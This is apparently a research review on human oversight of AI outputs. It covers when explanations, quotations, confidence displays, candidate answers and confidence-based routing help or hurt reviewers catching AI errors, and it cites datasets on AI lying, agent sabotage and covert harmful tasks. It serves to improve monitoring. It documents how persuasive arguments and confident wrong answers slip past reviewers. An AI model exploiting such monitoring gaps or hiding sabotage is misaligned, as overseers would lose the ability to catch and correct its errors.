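Most of the explanations in these older experiments were highlights, charts or short notes. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such arguments affect people's judgement. They asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers included an explanation, some included three clickable sources, some included both and some included neither.

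| What people saw | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone helped people catch more errors and reject fewer right answers. When an explanation accompanied the sources, most of the improvement in catching errors disappeared. People caught a low share of errors in all conditions, partly because the researchers picked questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study.

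The best display depends on how much harm a missed error does. If these rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people who saw only sources would catch about nine more errors per 1,000 answers than people who also saw an explanation, but they would reject about 58 more right answers. Leaving out the explanation would be worthwhile only if missing an error did about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. A safety team might well consider missed errors that harmful, but a team running a customer help line probably wouldn't.

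The benefit of sources is a little surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People who did click were right more often (60.1% compared with 49.2%), but this may be because careful people click more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, so the experiment can't show what happens when an AI gives plausible citations to the wrong material.

People also caught more errors when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People caught 30.3% of the errors with a self-contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one, so they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Since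 the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, something else about those questions may have helped people catch the errors.

Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, their average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.47 with one. If reviewers are asked to escalate whenever they feel unsure, adding explanations could therefore lead them to escalate fewer of the AI's errors.

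Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar mismatch by revealing the AI's help in stages. Twenty-seven students tried to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the image. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, then rose when they saw the explanation. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

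Not every study finds that explanations raise confidence. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people with AI help were slightly more confident than people without it, but found no evidence that explanations raised their confidence further. Fluent text may raise confidence more than older kinds of explanation, although this is hard to conclude from Cohen and colleagues' study because of its heatmaps.

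### Experiments in which explanations helped

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved decisions, but mostly because people followed the AI more. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that had examined the cars' photographs and specifications. Adding a written explanation raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. People accepted 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

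Even the best group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, while someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. The explanations brought people closer to that 75% without making them any better at spotting errors. That might satisfy a company that wants good decisions on average from a good AI, but it doesn't help when reviewers are relied on to stop mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the specifications, hoping that disagreement between the two would make people suspicious. But people took agreement as reassurance and made little use of disagreement. Their rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The researchers had chosen cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not, which participants had no reason to expect. The display might work better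 where agreement does indicate accuracy.

The clearest success comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT logic questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The model was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
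| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with AI-written explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and caught more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%. Blind agreement is an unlikely explanation, since it would have led them to catch fewer wrong answers.

The study was small, though, with only 20 students in each group. The group with AI-written explanations caught 38 of 80 errors, while the group with only the answer caught 22 of 80. Everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the result depends heavily on how convincing those four arguments were. The other groups also accepted surprisingly few of the right answers. Even so, the result rules out the claim that explanations never help people catch errors. The explanations may have helped because students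 could compare each argument with the passage in front of them. That ability also matters when sorting outputs by how people can check them.

The probabilities did little to help reviewers catch errors on these questions, partly because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On a set of visual puzzles, where a different model spread its probabilities more widely, people who saw the probabilities caught 37.5% of the errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Before relying on a confidence display, an organisation should check how often the AI gives confident wrong answers on the organisation's own material, since the display will make those answers look reliable.

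### Whether trained reviewers do better

Many of these participants were online workers earning a few dollars for an unfamiliar task. A radiologist or security engineer knows far more and has a reputation to protect, so we might expect them to read an explanation more critically. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to experts in high-stakes work.

Lack of motivation probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues paid an extra bonus to people who scored above 90%, a score nobody could reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of participant, though that comparison has the same weakness as their comparison of explanations.

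Studies of clinicians suggest that expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but that experts still miss many. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists. Moderately experienced radiologists did hardly better than beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their accuracy was 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

The same weakness appears with other kinds of images. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. According to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about the study, the physicians could not effectively filter out the bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even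 after being told the system was unreliable. It also describes pathologists who performed better overall with an AI assistant but followed its mistakes on hard cases.

These studies show that experts can be misled, but most of them didn't test whether explanations protect experts. One that did used chest X-rays and an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy. The explanations showed that the AI relied on parts of the image unrelated to the patient's condition, which the researchers thought clinicians would notice. But Jabbour, one of the researchers, told the medical news outlet MDedge that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on clinicians' overreliance, and a doctor outside the study told MDedge that they did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

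Medical images may be an unusually hard case, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced an AI's conclusion but not why. An engineer reading an explanation of a code change can compare it with the code. The evidence on experts is therefore too narrow to predict how AI safety specialists would perform, though it is a reason not to assume that training reviewers will solve the problem. An organisation that plans to rely on these specialists needs to measure what share of errors they catch in the kind of outputs they will review.

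### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might catch more errors if they had to think before reading the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

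The researchers tested three designs meant to stop people from quickly agreeing with the AI, an approach they called cognitive forcing. In one, people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. The table combines the designs within each approach.

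| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing raised the share of AI errors that people caught from 8% to 27%, but overall accuracy barely changed. The two averages imply that people with forcing did roughly five percentage points worse on questions the AI got right, which about cancelled the benefit. If missing an error does more harm than overriding a correct answer, forcing was a clear improvement.

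It was still well below the 49% that people achieved without any AI. The experiment can't show that the explanations caused this gap, because every group that saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation. Seeing a wrong answer may by itself have caused much of the gap. Adding a warning about the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference.

The experiment also doesn't show that judging first is especially effective. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so a delay might work as well as having people answer first. In Zhang and colleagues' income task, the confidence score didn't improve workers' accuracy, even though they all guessed before seeing the AI's help.

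People are more likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are less sure of their own first answer. In Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzles, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This helps only if their confidence is well founded. Otherwise, reviewers may reject good advice when they are confident but wrong, and accept bad advice when they are right but unsure.

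People may also resist a process that makes them think harder. Across Buçinca and colleagues' designs, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing a review screen. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement for the ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong.

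Judging first is practical when the reviewer can produce an answer quickly, as a radiologist can with a scan. It is much less practical when the AI has written 2,000 lines of code or a long research report, because the reviewer would have to redo the work to reach an independent answer. A reviewer could instead write down what a correct result should look like, or which mistakes would be most serious, before opening the AI's version. None of these experiments tested that substitute, so it may not produce the improvement that Buçinca and colleagues found.

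## Choosing what AI help to show reviewers and which outputs to send them

When an output is too long for reviewers to produce their own answer first, an organisation can still protect their judgement by showing them an AI's findings but not its conclusion. It can also send reviewers only the outputs on which they are likely to do better than the AI, and use the AI's answer for the rest. Making this choice case by case is called routing.

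Many of the experiments on explanations used tasks such as guessing incomes or spotting fake hotel reviews. Four later studies used tasks closer to AI oversight, such as checking the facts in a chatbot's answers or looking for deception in an AI agent's transcripts. Their results mostly agree on what to show reviewers but differ on routing (choosing which outputs to send them), which worked in one study and hardly at all in two others.

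### Evidence with and without a verdict

The most detailed comparison of displays comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an AI fact-checker and tested how each part of its output affected the people who used it. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three specially trained human fact-checkers as the correct answer.

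The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while online workers who did their own research without its help were right 75.1% of the time. The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and the researchers used those to compare displays. They split workers into ten groups of about 70 and gave each group different help.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
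|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
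| Two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change |

**Search results alone** gave people a list of queries, links and snippets. People took longer with this display than with any other, and their accuracy barely changed.

Search results with selected quotations were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. People accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts and did no worse when its verdict was wrong. An AI can find a good source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so its quotations may have been useful even when its verdict was wrong.

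Reasoning without a verdict helped when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse than without help, but the difference could be due to chance. The same was true of a verdict alone. At least one of these drops narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result doesn't show that a verdict alone is harmless.

**A verdict with a confidence score** made people significantly worse at judging the sentences the AI got wrong, although every score they saw for those sentences was low. A label such as "low (60%)" still implies that the AI is more likely to be right than wrong.

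**A verdict with evidence and reasoning** raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. People were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. Adding the confidence score didn't eliminate this drop in accuracy.

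For every 1,000 sentences like these, adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations would lead reviewers to overrule about 40 fewer correct AI answers but accept about 75 more wrong ones. Showing only the quotations is therefore better even if both mistakes are equally bad.

Warnings evidently weren't enough. All the groups with help had read that the fact-checker was still learning and could mislead them, and every verdict included the words "could be incorrect".

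The successful display might not work as well under other conditions. In this experiment, software had checked that each quotation matched the web page word for word, so people never saw an invented source, and the fact-checker was trying to find the truth. An AI trying to mislead a reviewer could quote accurately but leave out passages that count against its claim, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would notice.

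### Candidate answers and divided questions

One possible compromise is to show reviewers several answers, so that they get ideas from the AI but still have to choose. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some questions needed a web search or a close reading of a long story, and others needed expert scientific knowledge. In three of the datasets, reviewers had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

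More than 420 people answered the questions without help. The researchers then took the questions on which the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident and showed 46 other people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions in the final comparison, people were 28.4% accurate without help and 38.3% accurate with it, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the gain came from questions the AI answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and people did adopt one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. But they caught no fewer errors than people without help, so the result is milder than the one for the full fact-checking display.

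The researchers read through individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem. When a question was about a long story, people could use the suggested answer to work out which passage to look for. On tedious problems, such as nested true-or-false statements, people seemed to use the suggestion to avoid the work.

Shi and colleagues ran a larger test of candidate answers, with three answers instead of two. The 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on subjects including lies told by AI models, sabotage by AI agents and unsafe plans. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's confidence to stop people from picking the answer it was most confident in. People who saw the candidates caught far fewer AI errors, as the worked example of catch rates showed.

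That precaution helped little. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% of the time in one about which reply a person in a conversation had preferred. The AI presumably wrote a more convincing rationale for the answer it ranked first, although the researchers didn't test this.

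They also tried dividing the work between people and Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The catch rate fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8%, while accuracy on questions that Gemini had right rose by 11.5 percentage points. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the parts, so there was little division of work and people were mostly reviewing its answers again.

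Results varied widely between datasets. Candidate answers and divided questions each raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when law or medicine treats groups of people differently. On questions that needed a web search, the three candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably because the AI that wrote them couldn't search. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with divided questions and 81.2% with candidate answers.

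Shi and colleagues' comparisons are observational, with no confirmed random assignment. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted ratings of agents' plans, and 13 supplied all those on law and medicine, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have produced much of the difference. The overall fall in errors caught is easier to believe because it appeared with two AI models and agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people a verdict with reasons.

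### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also argue for each possible answer and leave the choice to the reviewer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this on people who knew little about the subjects they had to judge: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 in an open chat for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each answer.

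The participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, below the AI's 75%. They gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had initially got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. This rate slightly overstates how often people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model had switched to supporting the right answer, which left no error to catch. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together useful facts, or both.

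People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the planned tests showed no clear overall benefit. In a further analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that these readers were significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong, and saw no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This is promising, although they hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

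In the Google DeepMind experiment, Jain and colleagues found that two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor hurt people compared with having no AI help. This is compatible with the result from Recchia and colleagues, who compared people who read both arguments with people who had only talked to an AI that was free to argue for its own answer. Arguments for both sides may therefore undo some of the harm of hearing one side without making people do better than they would on their own.

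Jain and colleagues also suspect that they tested a poor version. They hadn't trained the AI to argue for both answers, and the display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have stopped reading. Neither experiment included a debate over several rounds.

### Research after reading the AI's answer

Reviewers in these experiments might have caught more errors with more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues gave reviewers both in a second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. The freelancers were paid $17.50 per question, far more than in most experiments of this kind. Before researching each question, every participant read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had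 written that they could research to check its answer.

The list of suggested research questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful, so a better list might help. But neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer, despite about 16 hours of research each.

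The participants stated how likely each answer was to be correct at three points: before reading the AI's answer, after reading it and after their research. When the AI was wrong, research made them more confident in its answer. Their confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research was still somewhat informative. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. An AI's argument usually contains many true statements, and a reviewer who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion.

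That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that online evidence is also misleading on the questions the AI gets wrong. If it is, people would have drifted towards the wrong answer even without seeing the AI's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to track the confidence of people who research the same questions without an AI answer.

The researchers also recruited a small group who worked without AI, but they report only its accuracy. Its ten members averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. With ten people this could easily be luck, but we would also expect it if seeing the AI's answer pulled nearly everyone towards the AI's score, which would help the weakest reviewers and hold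 back the best.

### Routing by the AI's confidence

The simplest routing rule uses the AI's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and asks a person otherwise. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and counting how often the usable runs agreed. They sent people the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the same sentences they used to compare displays.

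On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes there and the AI's verdicts everywhere else raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. When people in a later round also saw the search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. This was complementarity on a realistic task, with an AI that was clearly better than its reviewers on average.

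The gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measuring accuracy on the rest. They left out one dataset on which the AI was right 98% of the time. Their best routing rules produced right answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, or about four more right answers in 952. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the true effect could well be zero.

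Shi and colleagues tested several routing rules on 260 set-ups, which combined different datasets, confidence measures, ways of rescaling confidence and kinds of human help. Even with the rule that turned out best for each set-up, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better of the two sources. This is a demanding comparison, since an organisation might not know in advance which source is better for a given kind of question. Still, routing was also far less accurate than a perfect choice between the two would have been.

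| | AI alone | People alone (majority vote) | Effect of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | +1.6 points over AI alone |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | +0.4 points over AI alone |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points against the better source |

### Why routing worked on one task and hardly at all on others

The gain in Xu and colleagues' study was small partly because people and the AI differed greatly in accuracy. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which left little room for routing to improve accuracy. But that can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate and a perfect choice between them would have added more than 12 percentage points. Their routing rules failed because they didn't identify when to choose the person.

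Using an AI's confidence to choose which outputs to send to reviewers requires discrimination, meaning that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. An AI that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which answers are wrong.

AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5-mini's best score was about 0.81 across all kinds of question. On the three datasets about suspicious AI behaviour, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the model's confidence, and all of them scored about 0.5.

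Some of those useless measures were well calibrated. After rescaling, one differed from the AI's actual accuracy by only about five percentage points on average, yet had an AUROC of 0.52. Rescaling can bring confidence closer to accuracy on average, for example by turning every 95% into 75%, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same score. An organisation that asks a supplier only whether a model is "well calibrated" could therefore be reassured about a score that is useless for routing.

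Even if an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, sending the low-confidence answers to reviewers doesn't help when people find the same questions hard. In the fact-checking study, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the low-confidence sentences, so people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy fell to 37.7% on its least confident answers, so its confidence identified difficult questions. But a majority vote of unassisted people was right on only 35.2% of those questions, so sending them to people would not have improved accuracy.

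These results suggest two checks before using an AI's confidence to decide which outputs people review. The AI should be wrong noticeably more often when its confidence is low, and people should do better than the AI on those low-confidence outputs. Both checks require verified answers and should be done separately for each kind of output. In Shi and colleagues' study, rescaling reduced the calibration error across all the datasets combined, but the error within individual datasets stayed large.

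### Confidently wrong answers

A confidence threshold also keeps some errors from ever reaching a reviewer. This was a serious limitation even in the fact-checking study, where the AI made about 236 errors in 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to reviewers. The other 125 or so, more than half, had high confidence scores, so no one reviewed them. Even if the reviewers had made no mistakes, accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

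This arrangement may suit a company that wants fewer false sentences overall, since people read only 15% of the material and saw nearly half the errors. It works poorly for catching rare and dangerous errors, particularly if the AI doesn't recognise them as doubtful. In one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as organising emails, and may also secretly carry out a harmful task. GPT-5-mini judged only 59.4% of these transcripts correctly while remaining highly confident, so a confidence threshold would have sent people very few of its mistakes.

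Developers might instead try to route questions by type, and Xu and colleagues found some patterns that seem to support this. On one dataset, people were better than the AI at detecting manipulation by an AI tutor, such as steering the conversation towards someone's email address, but worse at detecting technical threats such as suspicious links. On questions that needed a web search, people tended to correct the AI on simple lookups, and the AI tended to be right when an answer required several linked facts.

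Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written instructions that another AI, GPT-5.4-mini, used to assign each question to a person or the AI. Assigning questions this way was on average about one percentage point less accurate than using the AI for everything, a difference that could be chance. On the lie-detection questions, it was 4.6 points more accurate than the AI but 7 points less accurate than people alone. On the cultural questions, it was 6.9 points less accurate than the AI. The patterns came from fairly small samples in the earlier study and evidently didn't carry over well to new material.

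Signals from inside the model didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues trained several tools to predict whether a small model's answer was right or whether a person would do better, based partly on the model's internal activity. Some helped on particular datasets, but none consistently beat the model or the person alone, whichever was better. Larger models may give clearer signals, though outside organisations usually can't inspect their internal activity.

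Some kinds of help can make routing worse. A routing rule already uses the AI's answer in most of the cases where the AI is right, so help that makes people agree with the AI adds little. People contribute mainly by occasionally correcting the AI. Shi and colleagues found that, after routing, showing people candidate answers had largely stopped improving accuracy on questions the AI got right, but still lowered it by 7.2 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong. Dividing the questions made people more confident, so the rule selected their answers more often, but the combined accuracy was not clearly different from routing without help.

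### Effects of practice and bonuses

The fact-checking study offers rare evidence of what happens as reviewers gain experience, because Jain and colleagues reused the same pool of workers in later rounds. Unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

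One likely reason is that practised workers had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations gave them little new information, while its verdict could still mislead them. Professional reviewers are probably more like these workers than like beginners, which is a reason to doubt that an evidence display will help an experienced team.

Practice may also have contributed to the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% with routing, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The 89.3% came from unassisted people in the first round, and the 91.3% came from people with quotations in a later round open to all earlier participants. In the last round, which tested both groups at about the same time, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw the quotations. Both beat the AI's 87.7%, but the quotations added almost nothing.

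These experiments give little support to an earlier finding that larger rewards for accuracy reduce overreliance. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but overall accuracy didn't significantly change. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted people.

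The bonus may have helped people who worked without AI. On sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted people were right 67.1% of the time with a bonus and 61.4% without one. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is consistent with people putting the extra effort into their own research when they have no AI verdict to follow.

Recchia and colleagues also found no effect of an unusual bonus in their first experiment. Half the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated how they questioned the model became substantially more accurate, but nobody earned it. The bonus didn't directly reward right answers, so we can infer little from the null result about ordinary pay.

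In the second experiment, the later participants could earn $15 for each right answer, up to 45 answers, and they still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers after doing research. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign the bonus at random, so they can't tell what effect it had, but it clearly didn't remove the problem.

### What to show, what to withhold and whom to ask first

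For reviewers new to a task, the best-supported display is a short list of relevant quotations that link to their sources and that software has confirmed are genuine. For experienced reviewers, the organisation should compare this display with no AI help, because the display may only slow them down. In the fact-checking study, every kind of help made people take longer over each sentence.

When a second AI checks an output, such as a model that inspects a programming agent's command and labels it safe, it is best to show reviewers its verdict, reasoning and confidence score only after they have recorded a judgement. Reviewers still have to see the command itself. If the output is an answer with an argument attached, they could research the question before reading it, although none of these studies tested that order directly.

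If reviewers don't see the AI's verdict, they will overrule the AI more often when it is right. This drawback is easier to justify when the reviewer is there to stop rare and serious mistakes than when the work is routine.

The AI can review outputs first if its confidence has passed both checks on the organisation's own material. People then see only the low-confidence outputs, without the AI's verdict, and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which gives them a chance to catch errors the AI made with high confidence. Among the tasks covered here, this arrangement has worked only for fact-checking against web sources.

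Where confidence is uninformative, as in the tests on suspicious AI behaviour, the organisation shouldn't use a confidence threshold to choose what people see. A person and an AI could instead judge the important cases independently, and an expert could settle their disagreements. These studies didn't test that procedure, and it would miss every error that the person and the AI share. Replacing the person with a second AI would probably miss more. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model gave it would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for pairing either model with people in the same way.

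## Sorting outputs by how they can be checked

Xu and colleagues noticed that an AI's suggestions helped people most when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem. The main theory of when explanations work generalises this. It says that explanations help reviewers catch errors if they reduce the effort needed to check an answer, called verification cost, and otherwise don't, however clear or honest they are.

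### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld illustrate the theory with a maze. Suppose an AI has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a reviewer must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the reviewer can check whether the line crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly have solutions that are very slow to find but quick to check.

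A route drawn through a maze only helps to confirm that the maze can be solved. If the line crosses a wall, that route is invalid, but another might still exist. This matters for oversight because many safety claims are about something being absent. A reviewer can check a report of a security hole by running the attack, but has no equally quick way to check a report that a program has no security holes.

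A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which exit has the shortest route. A line to the chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. They predict that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest route to every exit. Reviewers could then compare the three lines, but they would still have to trust that each was the shortest route to its exit.

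Most explanations in published experiments show what influenced the AI's answer, which is different from showing that the answer is right. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations and credit the explanations with raising performance above that of people or AI alone in only five. In all five, the explanations helped people check the answer. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

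The format of an explanation matters less than whether it can settle the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia can settle a factual question, but highlighted adjectives in a beer review may not settle whether the writer liked the beer. Nor does an explanation have to describe how the AI really reached its answer. If an AI guessed the exit and drew a route afterwards, the reviewer could still check the route. (An accurate account of the AI's reasoning may be more useful to developers who want to find faults in the system.)

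Some explanations help by exposing a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. But AI systems often give plausible explanations for wrong answers and sometimes give bad explanations for right ones, so a doctor who notices the stray mark still has to work out whether the patient has cancer.

### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested how the effort needed to check an AI's answer affected 731 online workers. Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests found it on their own. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

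The first study compared showing people the AI's suggestion alone with showing them the suggestion and a highlighted route through the maze. The route reduced overreliance on 50-by-50 mazes but made no clear difference on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. Small mazes take so little effort to solve that the route saves hardly any.

In the second study, some people got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of the highlighted line. The list contained the same information, but people had to follow it step by step. They accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the line on both medium and large mazes, and the list was no better than no explanation. This is discouraging for overseeing language models, because their explanations are mostly text.

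The third study made errors obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, but that is a very small group. Software that can detect where a route crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking a person.

In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze rather than one cent. Bonuses did not clearly help in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Perhaps people who try harder can reliably spot a wrong route through a maze, but not a flaw in a persuasive argument.

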